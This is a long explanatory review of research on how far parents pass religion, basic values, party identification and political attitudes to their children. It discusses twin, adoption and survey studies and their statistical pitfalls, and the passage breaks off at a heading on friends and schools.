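Religious decline in the United States has stopped or slowed sharply since about 2020. Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 70% of adults identified with a religion in 2026, compared with 71% in 2020. PRRI (2026), a separate research organisation, surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025 and also found little change from the year before.

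Although overall levels of religion in the U.S. have held steady, Cooperman and colleagues (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any birth cohort they could follow over time had become more religious in recent years. That counts against Bengtson's 2013 prediction that baby boomers would return to church within a decade or two as they grew old.

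Pew found that Americans aged 23 to 26 were among the least religious in the country, while those aged 18 to 22 attended church at higher rates than anyone else, according to Crossmap News' *Pew* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the younger group will stay religious, because many of them still live with their parents and most Americans who leave a religion do so by 30. In 2025, 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002 identified with a religion, according to OSV News, well below the national figure. As they replace older Americans, the national figure will start to fall again unless they or later cohorts become more religious.

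## Basic values, moral views and attitudes to other groups

Broad values such as security or kindness are harder to pin down than a party or a church, which has a name that a child can learn and repeat. Nearly everyone holds these values to some degree, so psychologists ask people how much each one matters to them compared with the others. On some of these measures parents and children look very alike, but two strangers from the same country often do too.

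### Ten values and how researchers measure them

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Makarova, Döring and colleagues (2025), in *Research on value development in the school context*, explain, he distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Values next to each other share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Researchers often merge the ten into four groups:

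| Group | Basic values | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Helping the people around you |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Being rich and owning expensive things |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Following rules even when nobody is watching |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Having adventures and an exciting life |

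Self-transcendence is opposed to self-enhancement, and conservation to openness to change. A teacher who urges pupils to outdo their classmates may therefore find it hard to promote kindness at the same time.

Studies often measure adults' values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes imaginary people and asks how similar the respondent is to each one. Some respondents say they resemble nearly all of them. Researchers correct for this by subtracting each person's average from their answers. The scores then show the person's priorities, so someone scores high on self-transcendence only by rating it above other values.

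Young children rank pictures instead, each with a short caption such as "to help others". *Parent-Child Value Similarity in Families with Young Children* (Döring, Makarova and colleagues, 2017) reports that eight- to eleven-year-olds' scores on the four groups of values correlated between .25 and .63 with the same child's scores a year earlier, and between .14 and .43 with scores from two years earlier. A parent's answers are unlikely to predict a child's much better than the child's own earlier answers do.

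### Life goals, work values and prejudice

*Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* (Ferber, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies comparing the life goals of parents and their children. Parents' and children's interest in wealth, image and status correlated at .33 across 17 studies, which means parent and child fall on the same side of the median about 61% of the time. For personal growth, relationships, community and health, the correlation was .25 across 10 studies, which puts them on the same side about 58% of the time. Kashima cites a lower estimate for life goals, about .10, from a single dataset.

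The results varied widely between studies. For wealth, image and status, the correlation between parents and children was .15 when the children were 11 to 14, .42 when they were 15 to 17, and .27 when they were older. These were mostly different children in different studies, and only three studies covered the youngest group, so the figures don't show that any child first moved closer to their parents and then moved further away.

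Part of the similarity between parents and children may have little to do with goals. Children also cared somewhat more about wealth, image and status when their parents cared more about growth and relationships. That correlation was .13 overall and .21 in studies where parents described their own goals. It may arise because members of some families rate everything as important, which looks like a shared value unless researchers correct for it.

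Thirty studies from 11 countries, covering 19,987 people, show a moderate link between parents' and children's work values. The children's median age was about 18, and the match with fathers was weaker among older children. Over a longer period, however, Johnson, Mortimer and Heckhausen (2020) found that parents' and children's work values matched most closely when the children were in their late thirties. They used a survey that began in 1988 with ninth graders in St. Paul, Minnesota, and included their parents. In the Michigan families, by contrast, the match on political party was far weaker when the children were 50 than when they were 18.

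One explanation is that jobs shape values. The sociologist Melvin Kohn argued that people with freedom at work come to prize independence, that people under close supervision come to prize obedience, and that both teach their children accordingly. Burger, Mele and colleagues (2025) tested part of this on the St. Paul families in *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work*. Parents with more freedom at work cared more about interesting, independent work, and their children tended to share that preference and to have more freedom in their own jobs by age 37 or 38. But if Kohn was right, some parents and children may also have become alike because they ended up in similar jobs, which would help explain a match that grows stronger once the children have settled into careers.

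Degner and Dalege (2013), in *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?*, pooled 131 studies of attitudes to other social groups, with more than 45,000 parent-child pairs. They describe the average correlation as medium-sized, which usually means about .2 or .3, depending on the scale used. The correlation did not clearly differ between feelings, beliefs and behaviour, between mothers and fathers, or between sons and daughters. It varied with the child's age, but Degner and Dalege attributed this to how closely the questions for parents matched those for children. Mismatched questions could also explain some of the age differences in life goals.

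As with politics, asking children about their parents' prejudice may inflate the correlation between the two generations, according to *A Chip Off the Old Block*, a study of prejudice in parents and children. Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen (2025) pooled 75 studies with 46,034 respondents in *Socialisation and ethnic majorities' attitudes towards ethnic minorities*. They similarly found that people's attitudes to minorities were closer to the norms they thought others held than to those others actually held. These attitudes were also closer to the norms of peers than to those of parents.

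Researchers know much less about how people reason through moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Chen, Liu and Nolasco, who studied this in 171 parents and their adult children, call the subject underexplored.

It is also unclear which basic values families share most. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites a study of 98 East German students and their parents, in which self-transcendence values were more stable between generations than self-enhancement values. The life-goal figures show the opposite pattern, with parents and children matching slightly better on wealth and status (.33), which are self-enhancement goals, than on growth and relationships (.25). The margins of error overlap, though, so the difference could be chance.

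### How alike strangers are

Döring and colleagues compared whole value profiles instead of one value at a time. They surveyed 261 Swiss families with children aged seven to nine and 157 German families with children aged six to eleven, and correlated each parent's scores on four groups of values with their child's. The average correlation was .53 in Switzerland and .46 in Germany.

These figures look higher than the .33 for life goals, but they measure something else. The .33 means that parents who care more than other parents about money tend to have children who care more than other children about money. The .53 means that parent and child put the four groups in a similar order, which two strangers might also do. An imaginary family shows how misleading this can be:

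| | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's average | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Child | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

This parent cares more than most people about rules and safety, and less about adventure. The child differs from the country's average by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction. Their profiles still correlate at .55, about the same as the average Swiss pair's, because both put kindness first and power last. If one subtracts the country's average from both profiles, the correlation becomes −1.

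Döring and colleagues made a similar correction using large national surveys, and the average similarity fell to .09 in Switzerland and .06 in Germany. They interpreted these values as effectively zero, in line with earlier studies of adolescents.

The correction probably goes too far, because it subtracts the national profile from the parent's scores but not from the child's. In the example, even a child whose profile exactly matched the parent's would score only .41. The true family resemblance is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than .09 or .06, though still well below .53.

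The national profile also helps to explain differences between the sexes. Mothers matched their children better than fathers did in the Swiss families, and daughters matched their parents better than sons did in the German ones. These mothers and daughters were closer to the national profile, so they would have matched strangers better too. Their closer matches may therefore not mean that mothers teach values more successfully or that daughters are more receptive.

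Pseudo-pairs offer a more direct way to remove what everyone shares:

1. Measure the values of every parent and child, and calculate how similar each real pair is.
2. Match each child at random with a parent from another family in the sample.
3. Calculate the similarity of these pseudo-pairs in the same way, and repeat the matching many times so that one lucky draw doesn't affect the result.
4. Subtract the average for pseudo-pairs from the average for real pairs.

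The remaining similarity is specific to the family, but parents may not have caused it. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) points out that children also influence their parents, that parents and children share genes, and that similar surroundings may have shaped both. In twin studies cited by Kandler (2016), genes account for some of the similarity.

The result also depends on who the strangers are. The remainder includes whatever the family shares with its region, class or ethnic group if researchers draw the strangers from the whole country, but not if they draw them from the same neighbourhood. Kashima describes a study of how much immigrant and native-born adolescents in ten countries valued family obligations. The views of their own ethnic group helped to predict the answers of all the adolescents, but the views of the wider community helped to predict only those of the native-born.

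The social scientist Klaus Boehnke called this shared climate of values the zeitgeist. In his test, mentioned earlier, three strangers predicted a child's values about as well as the mother did. Strangers drawn at random from one uniform population should not be able to predict a child's score on a single value. So the strangers must have shared something with the child, such as a region, or the comparison must have covered several values at once. Boehnke also found that the zeitgeist mattered more when a child's parents disagreed with each other.

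A Chinese study points in the same direction. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, *Family Influence or Zeitgeist?* (Li et al., 2026) compared 1,055 real parent-child pairs with pseudo-pairs. The real pairs were significantly more alike, so families had some influence of their own, though a statistically significant difference in a sample this large can be small. Children were also more likely to share their parents' values when the parents agreed with each other. Among young adults, values such as achievement and distinction followed the general trend of society more and the family less.

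### What parents hope for

Parents may want their children to hold different values from their own. An adventurous mother, for example, may hope for a cautious son. Döring and colleagues asked parents to fill in the questionnaire a second time, with the answers they would like their child to give. Swiss couples did this together, while German mothers and fathers did it separately.

Parents in both countries hoped most for self-transcendence and least for self-enhancement, and on average their children had those priorities. The biggest gap between parents' hopes and children's values was over conservation, which covers rules, tradition and safety. There the children were closer to the adults of their country than to their own parents' hopes. Swiss parents hoped for an average score of −.30, but the children scored .02 and Swiss adults −.08. In Germany the parents' hopes averaged −.15 for mothers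 and −.12 for fathers, while the children scored .05 and German adults .01. Small differences between children's and adults' scores mean little because children ranked pictures and adults answered written questions. The averages also can't show whether individual children match their parents' own values or hopes more closely. Both seemed to matter in research on life goals, where Ferber and colleagues found that children cared more about wealth, image and status when their parents pursued those goals, and also when their parents encouraged those goals in them.

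Döring and colleagues mainly found that parents who hoped for more self-transcendence and less self-enhancement had children more like themselves. They suggest that such parents are warmer and better at explaining what they value. The similarity could also be because most children already put kindness above power, so a parent who does the same will match almost any child. Subtracting the national profile from only the parent's scores doesn't remove this effect, because a parent who cares about helping others even more than most people do will still tend to match children in general. Pairing these parents with unrelated children would show how much of the finding this effect explains.

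### What a correlation misses

Mothers, fathers and children in both countries put self-transcendence first on average and self-enhancement last. Döring and colleagues call the parents' priorities universal and say they confirm earlier research. Polish primary school children followed for two years also put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last. As they approached adolescence, openness to change became more important to them and conservation less important.

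Most of the disagreement about values in these surveys is between people in the same country. Across the four groups, the largest gap between the Swiss and German averages was .09, on conservation, while the standard deviation within each country was about .46. If the two countries were the same size, only about 1% of the variation in that score would come from the difference between their averages. Switzerland and Germany are neighbours with much culture in common, so countries further apart may well differ more.

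A correlation between parents' and children's values across families cannot detect values that everyone shares. If every parent and child in a survey put kindness above power by the same margin, there would be no differences for the parents' answers to predict, and the correlation could not be calculated. If the answers varied slightly at random, the correlation would be near zero. A researcher might then conclude that parents pass on almost nothing, even though every family agreed that kindness matters more than power.

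## Genes, upbringing and shared surroundings

Shared genes and shared surroundings can make children resemble their parents even if the parents taught them nothing. Children get half their genes from each parent, and genes affect temperament, which may affect how much a person likes order, novelty or ritual. To separate parents' influence from these other causes, researchers study twins, adoptees, and twins together with their parents and siblings.

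Genes alone could produce many of the correlations in the earlier sections. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If each gene adds a small effect and couples pair up at random, genes alone give a parent-child correlation of half the heritability. A value with a heritability of 50% would then show a correlation of .25 even if no parent taught it. Ferber and colleagues found this correlation for goals such as personal growth and community. The correlation is higher if couples resemble each other, because a child with a traditional mother then probably has a fairly traditional father too. With a correlation of .45 between spouses, the parent-child correlation becomes .25 × 1.45, or about .36.

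### Comparing identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variation between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If the home makes both kinds equally alike, identical twins should correlate at heritability plus shared environment, and fraternal twins at half the heritability plus shared environment. Subtracting one from the other leaves half the heritability, so:

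heritability = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

shared environment = identical twins' correlation − heritability

Whatever remains, up to 1, comes from experiences that the twins did not share and from measurement error.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites correlations from a 2016 German twin study by Kandler, Bell and Riemann. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security, convention and obedience. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups, especially one's own, rank above others. On authoritarianism, identical twins correlated at .88 and fraternal twins at .60, after correction for measurement error. The formula gives a heritability of .56 and a shared environment of .32. On social dominance orientation,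 the correlations were .66 and .62, which gives a heritability of only .08 and a shared environment of .58.

Shared environment includes more than parental influence, because twins also share classmates, teachers and friends, and they influence each other. It also leaves out some parental influence. If a father's preaching makes one daughter devout and puts the other off religion, it makes the sisters less alike, so it does not count as shared environment.

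The formula also relies on the equal-environments assumption, that surroundings make identical twins no more alike in their values than they make fraternal twins. Identical twins may spend more time together and have more friends in common. If that raised their correlation by .05, the formula would overstate heritability by .10, because it doubles the gap between the two correlations, and understate shared environment by .05.

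Twins who grew up in separate homes offer a partial check. *Authoritarianism revisited* combines 77 such pairs with 857 pairs who grew up together. Genes accounted for about 50% of the differences in authoritarianism and unshared experience for about 35%. Either shared environment or resemblance between spouses could explain the rest. Measures of family life correlated with authoritarianism among people who grew up with biological relatives, but not among adoptees. Parents' genes may therefore have influenced both the home and the child. The sample included few adoptees, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of the home.

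### Couples who think alike

Partners' political values correlate at .58, according to a 2023 meta-analysis that Kandler and colleagues cite. Partners with similar values pass similar genes to their children, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. Identical twins already share all of it, so the gap between the two kinds of twin shrinks, and the formula wrongly attributes some of the genetic influence to the home.

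Suppose the true heritability of a value is .50 and the true shared environment is .10. Identical twins then correlate at .60. If couples pair up at random, fraternal twins correlate at .35 and the formula gives the correct figures. If couples resemble each other enough for fraternal twins to share 60% of the relevant genetic variation, fraternal twins correlate at .40, and the formula gives a heritability of .40 and a shared environment of .20, twice the true figure.

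Genetic effects that depend on particular combinations of genes cause the opposite error, because identical twins always share those combinations and fraternal twins often do not. This widens the gap in similarity between the two kinds of twin, so the formula overstates heritability and understates the effect of the shared environment. Twin data alone cannot show which error is larger.

### Swedish adoptees and their two sets of parents

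*Like parent, like child*, a study of voter turnout in Sweden, describes adoption as a quasi-experiment that breaks the genetic link between parent and child. Any resemblance between adoptees and their adoptive parents cannot be genetic, unless agencies placed the children with families like the ones they were born into. Upbringing cannot explain a resemblance to birth parents they have never known.

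Most adoption studies know nothing about the birth parents, but Swedish registers often identify both sets. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, used them to study who stands for election, mostly to municipal councils. They compared 10,141 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980 with nearly two million other people born in the same years, across ten elections from 1982 to 2014. Their model is a simple regression:

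child's chance of running = constant + *a* × (birth parent ran) + *b* × (adoptive parent ran)

Here *a* covers genes and conditions in the womb, and *b* covers upbringing. In ordinary families, where the same parents provide both, the effect of having a parent who ran should equal *a* + *b*, and the researchers could check whether it did. The table shows how many percentage points a parent's candidacy added to the child's chance of running.

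| Who ran for office | Ordinary families | Adoptees: birth parent | Adoptees: adoptive parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Father | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Mother | 6.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Only about 2.3% of the non-adopted children ever ran, so an extra 5.4 points is a large effect. Among adoptees, *a* and *b* add up to 6.9 points, which is not significantly different from 5.4. Upbringing appears to account for about half of the family resemblance, but this estimate is imprecise because only 338 adoptees ran. Judging by the standard errors, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

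Mothers seem to matter almost entirely through upbringing, since the 1.4 points for birth mothers could easily be due to chance. The strong link between adoptive mothers and their daughters suggests that the daughters took their mothers as role models. It is less clear why birth parents matter. Oskarsson and colleagues found that neither sons' cognitive ability nor their aptitude for military service, both measured at conscription in Sweden, explained the link with birth parents.

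Resemblance between spouses also affects these estimates. Adoptive mothers' and fathers' candidacies correlated at .53, so a model that includes only the mother attributes some of the father's influence to her. For adoptees with all four parents on record, the adoptive mother's effect fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points when the model included both fathers and the birth mother. The correlation between birth parents was only .18, so the bias mostly inflates the estimated effect of upbringing.

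The Swedish design has other weak points. Social workers probably matched some children to similar families, most adoptees spent their first months elsewhere, and a few later learned who their birth parents were. The results held up when the researchers controlled for many parental characteristics, and when they included only adoptees whose birth and adoptive parents lived in different counties.

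Voting shows a similar division. Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, found that Swedish adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted and also if their adoptive parents did. According to Oskarsson and colleagues, the two contributions were about equal on average, but upbringing made more difference to adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote.

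Voting and running for office are behaviours, and a parent who sits on the local council can pass on contacts and know-how as well as convictions. Studies of attitudes come closer to measuring values.

### Political attitudes after the age of thirty

Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 American families, some adoptive and some biological, whose children were over 30. By that age, the children in the Michigan families already resembled their parents much less in party loyalty. Adoptive parents supply upbringing but not genes, so comparing them with biological parents, who supply both, separates the two influences. To take invented figures, if an attitude correlated at .40 between parent and child in biological families and .15 in adoptive ones, upbringing would account for .15 and genes for the other .25.

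According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, Willoughby and colleagues studied seven attitudes reported by parents and children: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism. They found both genetic and non-genetic transmission from both parents for most of these attitudes. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

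This ranking compares the seven attitudes with one another, so it does not mean that upbringing outweighed genes for political orientation. With only 394 families, the order of attitudes with similar estimates could also be due to chance.

Adoptive parents are a selected group. In Sweden they had more schooling and higher-status jobs than the birth parents. If adoptive parents also differ less from one another in their views, the correlation between their views and their children's will be lower even if upbringing has just as much influence, and genes will look more important than they are. A regression slope is less affected, because a narrower range of parents does not in itself flatten the line.

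### Adding twins' parents and siblings

Critics objected that twin research relied on twins alone. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues responded by adding the answers of twins' parents and other siblings. The extra relatives let researchers measure how much spouses resemble each other instead of assuming that they do not. They also help separate the effects of different kinds of shared surroundings. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, so if they are more alike, it is probably because they grew up at the same time. If parents and children are more alike than their genes imply, parents have probably influenced their children in some way apart from genes.

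Kandler and colleagues applied this design to 1,440 German twin families, including 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. The model separates parents' non-genetic influence from the influence of surroundings that only the twins share, and estimates how far parents' genes and the home they provide affect children in the same direction. For example, traditional parents may pass on genes that incline a child towards tradition and also take the child to church every week.

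Parents had a statistically significant influence on their children's authoritarianism apart from the genes they passed on. The overlap between genes and parental influence accounted for another 17% of the differences between people, after correction for measurement error. That 17% can't be attributed to either one alone, because it would disappear if either had no effect. Parents' non-genetic influence on group dominance was negligible. Experiences that family members did not share accounted for 37% of the differences in group dominance, compared with 14% for authoritarianism.

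The questionnaires had only four questions for each attitude, such as whether "obedience, discipline, and virtue" are the keys to a good life. Their estimated reliability was low, at .59 for authoritarianism and .50 for group dominance. Kandler and colleagues corrected for the measurement error and found the same contrast between the two attitudes, but the corrected models fitted the data less well. One index of fit was .88 for authoritarianism and .84 for group dominance, below the .90 that the researchers had treated as adequate for the questionnaires.

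Even with all these relatives, the model cannot estimate every influence at once. The researchers had to assume either that combinations of genes had no effect or that siblings shared no surroundings beyond what their parents provided. They also had to assume that genes and surroundings produced the same amount of variation in both generations, although the parents were mostly in their late forties and fifties and grew up when Germany was different.

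### Where the designs disagree

The studies conflict most on equality between groups. Willoughby and colleagues found that upbringing had one of its largest effects on egalitarianism. Kandler and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on preference for group dominance, which should be roughly the opposite of egalitarianism. The two questionnaires may have measured different things, and American parents may express their views on equality differently from German ones. Four questions may also have been too few to detect a modest influence.

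For political orientation, Willoughby and colleagues found a relatively large effect of upbringing, but Kandler and colleagues cite earlier German research in which the surroundings people shared within a generation mattered, rather than those parents passed on. The German findings on genes also differ. In the 2016 study, group dominance was hardly heritable by the simple twin formula, while in the 2025 study its genetic component was about as large as authoritarianism's.

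It is also unclear how the balance changes with age. Earlier studies found that genes mattered little for conservatism in adolescence and much more after about 21. Kandler and colleagues expected the same result, but found instead that the effect of surroundings shared only by the twins grew with age. For authoritarianism, this effect was negligible at 15 and significant in adulthood. They suggest this is because twins talk more about politics, with friends and with each other, as they grow up. Their samples may have been too small to detect a change in the role of genes. They also compared different people at each age, so the differences could be due to cohort rather than age.

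Upbringing probably explains about half of the family resemblance in voting and running for office, at least in Sweden. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for attitudes. Parents have some lasting influence on them apart from their genes, with the best evidence for general political orientation and authoritarianism. The raw correlation between parents and children probably overstates what parents taught more for religiousness and social liberalism than for other attitudes. This is probably less of a problem for church membership, since genes may affect how religious people become but can hardly make them Catholic rather than Lutheran.

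## What in a household makes children resemble their parents

Upbringing accounts for some of the likeness between parents and children, but twin and adoption studies do not show how a parent's view becomes a child's. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) describes this process in steps. A parent first has to give some sign of a preference, perhaps by complaining about a senator over dinner. The child has to read the sign correctly, which Ojeda and Hatemi call perception, and then either adopt the preference or reject it. Most political scientists had assumed that children simply absorb what their parents teach.

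### How many children know their parents' party

Ojeda and Hatemi used two American surveys in which parents named their own party, and children named both their own party and the one they thought their parents supported. One, from 1988, covered mostly white adults who were about 34 on average. The other, from 2006 and 2008, covered people of about 25 and their mothers.

| The child | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
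|---|---|---|---|
| Is right about the parent's party and shares it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Is right about it but does not share it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Is wrong about it and shares the party they attribute to the parent | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Is wrong about it and does not share the party they attribute to the parent | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

Only the first row counts as transmission in their model. Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, added the Michigan families to these two surveys, bringing the total to 4,852 parent-child pairs, and again found that parents passed on their party less than half the time.

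Fewer than a quarter of the children knew their parent's party and chose another, so most were not turning against their parents' politics. In the 1988 survey, children shared the party they thought their mother supported almost as often when they were wrong about it (about 61%) as when they were right (about 67%).

### Why the count differs from a correlation

A correlation compares the parent's answer with the child's own, regardless of what the child believes about the parent. Ojeda and Hatemi count only children who both know their parent's party and share it. If 70% of children know their mother's party and two-thirds of those share it, the count is about 47%, even though most children pass each step. In the 1988 survey, the count was 46.5% and the correlation between mothers and children was .39.

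Ojeda and Hatemi give the example of two children of Republican parents. The daughter knows her parents are Republicans and follows them. The son thinks they are Democrats, wants to be different, and becomes a Republican. Both children would appear as evidence of transmission in a correlation between parents' and children's parties, but only the daughter would be included in a count of children who knowingly adopt their parents' party.

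The count shares a weakness with percentage agreement, because it includes children who would have chosen the same party anyway.

Ojeda and Hatemi also report a correlation for each step. In 1988, mothers' actual party correlated at .70 with the party their children attributed to them, which correlated at .51 with the children's own. If a mother's party affected her child only through the child's belief about it, the correlation between their parties would be about .70 × .51, or .36. It was .39, so nearly all the likeness could have passed through the child's beliefs. The same calculation for the 2006–08 survey gives .38, but the actual correlation was .46, so more of the likeness may have come by other routes. For example, a mother who never mentions a party might raise her son to distrust big government and so make him more likely to vote Republican.

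These calculations probably overstate the importance of perception, because some children assume that a parent shares their own party. Surveys that ask children about their own party and their parent's at the same time can't show which belief came first.

Children may find it harder to perceive their parents' politics where there are more parties. *Navigating a complex landscape*, a dissertation on Dutch adolescents, argues that a fragmented and changeable party system makes political learning more difficult. For the same reason, European researchers often ask parents and children where they stand on a left-right scale instead of which party they support.

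### Talk and closeness affect different steps

The 2006–08 survey asked young adults how often they had heard the adults at home talk about politics. About 22% said never, and only 12% said very or extremely often. Children from homes with more political talk had more accurate beliefs about their mother's party, but they were not clearly more likely to adopt the party they attributed to her. Ojeda and Hatemi had expected this, because talking about politics shows children what a parent thinks but can lead to disagreement as easily as agreement.

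Closeness had the opposite pattern. In the 1988 survey, children reported whether their parents listened to their worries, understood how they thought, and would lend them a few hundred dollars. Those who reported more support were more likely to adopt the party they attributed to their parents, but no better at identifying their parents' actual party. A child who feels close to a parent but misreads their politics may therefore end up further from the parent's real position.

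Hatemi and Ojeda found the same division in 2020. More political homes improved perception but not adoption, while closeness and how strongly parents held their values improved adoption but not perception. The journal printed the wrong table for the perception results and published the right one in 2022. In the corrected table, children from more political homes judged their parents' party more accurately in both studies that measured this, and none of the tests showed that closeness helped them do so.

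The 2015 analysis doesn't rule out that political talk also makes children more likely to adopt their parents' views. The estimated effect on adoption was slightly positive, with a margin of error that included both zero and a modest effect. The evidence that talk helps children perceive those views is stronger than the evidence that it has no effect on adoption.

Children's education also seems to matter. Hatemi and Ojeda found that more educated children were more likely to reject the party they believed their parents supported. They concluded that education did not help children identify their parents' party, although in the corrected table it did in the 2006–08 survey.

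### Political homes and steady parents

Children match their parents on party much more closely in more political homes. Among the parent-child pairs that Jennings and colleagues surveyed in 1997, the slope for party identification was .19 in the least political homes and .73 in the most political. The overall slopes that year were .51 for children in their late teens and .39 for those in their mid-twenties.

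Jennings and colleagues also found that children matched their parents more closely when the parents' views were steady, though measurement error may explain some of this. The pattern held for nearly every slope. Steadiness predicted the match better than political engagement did for some attitudes, but not for party.

Parents can also be consistent across issues. A parent who is liberal on taxes, crime and abortion gives a child a simpler pattern to learn than a parent with mixed views does. Clinton Jenkins tested this with the Michigan families, pairing the first two generations in 1973 and the second and third in 1997. *Passing political views to the next generation*, a summary by ICPSR, the data archive that holds the surveys, reports that parents with consistently liberal or conservative views were significantly more likely to pass on their political attitudes. These parents probably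 also follow politics more closely, so it is hard to tell how much the consistency itself contributes.

The Survey Center on American Life (2024) reports a similar pattern for voting in a January 2024 survey. Of Americans whose parents had consistently voted Democratic, 62% were Democrats themselves, compared with 46% of those whose parents had mostly done so. For Republicans the figures were 57% and 43%. These figures depend on what adults remember, and people who share their parents' party may remember their parents as more loyal to it than they were.

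### When parents disagree

In the 1988 survey, the correlation between parents' and children's party was .48 when the parents agreed with each other. When they disagreed, it was .21 for mothers and .09 for fathers. Children whose parents disagreed perceived a parent's party less accurately and adopted the party they perceived less often, and the drop was larger for perception. The correlation between a father's party and the one his child attributed to him was .77 when the parents agreed and .38 when they did not.

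Ojeda and Hatemi suggest two reasons. Parents who agree give children the same message twice, and parents who disagree may avoid talking about politics because it causes tension.

These gaps exaggerate how much influence each parent loses when the two disagree. A Democratic mother's correlation with her child also reflects the father's influence, which adds to hers if he is a Democrat and works against it if he is a Republican. The correlation would therefore be lower in the divided home even if each parent had the same effect in both. The finding still matters for whole families, because couples who agree are more likely to raise children who share their party.

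### When political homes have the opposite effect

Political homes sometimes made children less like their parents, as they did on school integration in the 1960s. A likely reason is that teenagers from these homes followed the civil rights movement more closely, and it led many of them away from their parents' views.

Dinas (2013) makes a more general argument of this kind in *Why does the apple fall far from the tree?* Political parents pass on both their party and an interest in politics. When their children leave home, that interest leads them to talk about politics with new friends and colleagues, follow the news, and meet arguments against what they learned from their parents. The children most likely to take up their parents' party should therefore also be the most likely to drop it later.

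Dinas tested this by measuring how far the children in the Michigan families were from their parents' 1965 party, in 1965 and again in 1973. He scored how political each home was by the parents' interest in politics, their political reading, and activities such as voting, attending rallies and donating to a party. Children from more political homes moved further from their parents' 1965 party over those years. He found a similar pattern in other American data and in a British survey that ran from 1991 to 2008.

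Dinas reports in his summary that university moved the children of right-wing families further left when the families were more political. But the change was not always in a liberal direction. In the American South, young people from politically engaged homes led the move away from the Democrats during the 1960s.

Parents in the more political half of the homes were, if anything, steadier in their party than the other parents. Their party in 1965 correlated with their party in 1973 at .82, compared with .77 in the less political half. This is evidence against the idea that political parents changed party after 1965 and their children followed them.

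One weakness in the argument is that children do not reliably inherit their parents' interest in politics. In the Michigan families, followed to 1982, the children's interest resembled their parents' only modestly.

Dinas's finding is also compatible with children from political homes resembling their parents more overall. If agreement on party fell from 80% to 65% in political homes and from 60% to 55% in the rest, the children of political homes would have changed more but would still resemble their parents more. Some of the larger fall would occur simply because more of these children agreed with their parents to begin with, so more of them could stop agreeing.

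In the Michigan families, having a parent with a university degree had a very similar effect to growing up in a political home. But Dinas found that the effect of political homes remained after he accounted for parents' education, income and occupation. The education result comes only from the Michigan families, whose children reached adulthood during the Vietnam War, so it may not hold for other generations.

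### Parenting style and divorce

Psychologists distinguish between authoritative parents, who set clear rules, explain them and listen to their children's objections, and authoritarian parents, who demand a lot and show little warmth. Children may be more willing to take authoritative parents as models. *Parenting Styles, Socialization, and the Transmission of Political Ideology and Partisanship* (Murray and Mulvaney, 2012) found that a mother's style affected how well her ideology and party passed to her child.

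Weiss (2023), in *Intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology*, studied more than 4,000 parent-child pairs from 11 European countries, with children aged 18 to 35. How closely parents and children matched in left-right ideology varied with whether the children had experienced warmth, support for their independence, or strong control. Weiss used the children's descriptions of their parents because the children decide whether to follow them. But a daughter who has fallen out with her father over politics may describe him as colder than he was. The same problem affects the finding that warm fathers pass on their religion.

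Parenting style might also shape political views without the child copying anyone. Wegemer and Vandell, in *Parenting, Temperament, and Attachment Security as Antecedents of Political Orientation*, followed 1,364 Americans from early childhood to age 26 and linked their political orientation as adults to how fearful they had been as young children and to whether their mothers had held authoritarian beliefs about parenting. If conservative mothers are more likely to hold those beliefs, some children could grow up to resemble them politically without knowing their mothers' political views.

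The evidence that closeness helps is fairly good, since it comes from several studies of both religion and politics. There is less evidence on particular parenting styles, and less still on divorce. Divorce could weaken both perception and adoption, because a parent who moves out has fewer chances to talk with a child and the two may become less close. Bengtson's study of Californian families offers only indirect evidence on this. Grandparents in those families had more influence on religion when the parents had stayed married, but families' religious similarity fell less than he had expected from the rise in divorce.

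## Friends, schools and neighbourhoods

Parents also influence their children by choosing where the family lives and often which school the children attend. This makes it hard to tell how much friends and classmates influence children independently of parents. Friends usually agree with each other more than strangers do, but they may have become friends because they already agreed.

### Why agreement between friends proves little

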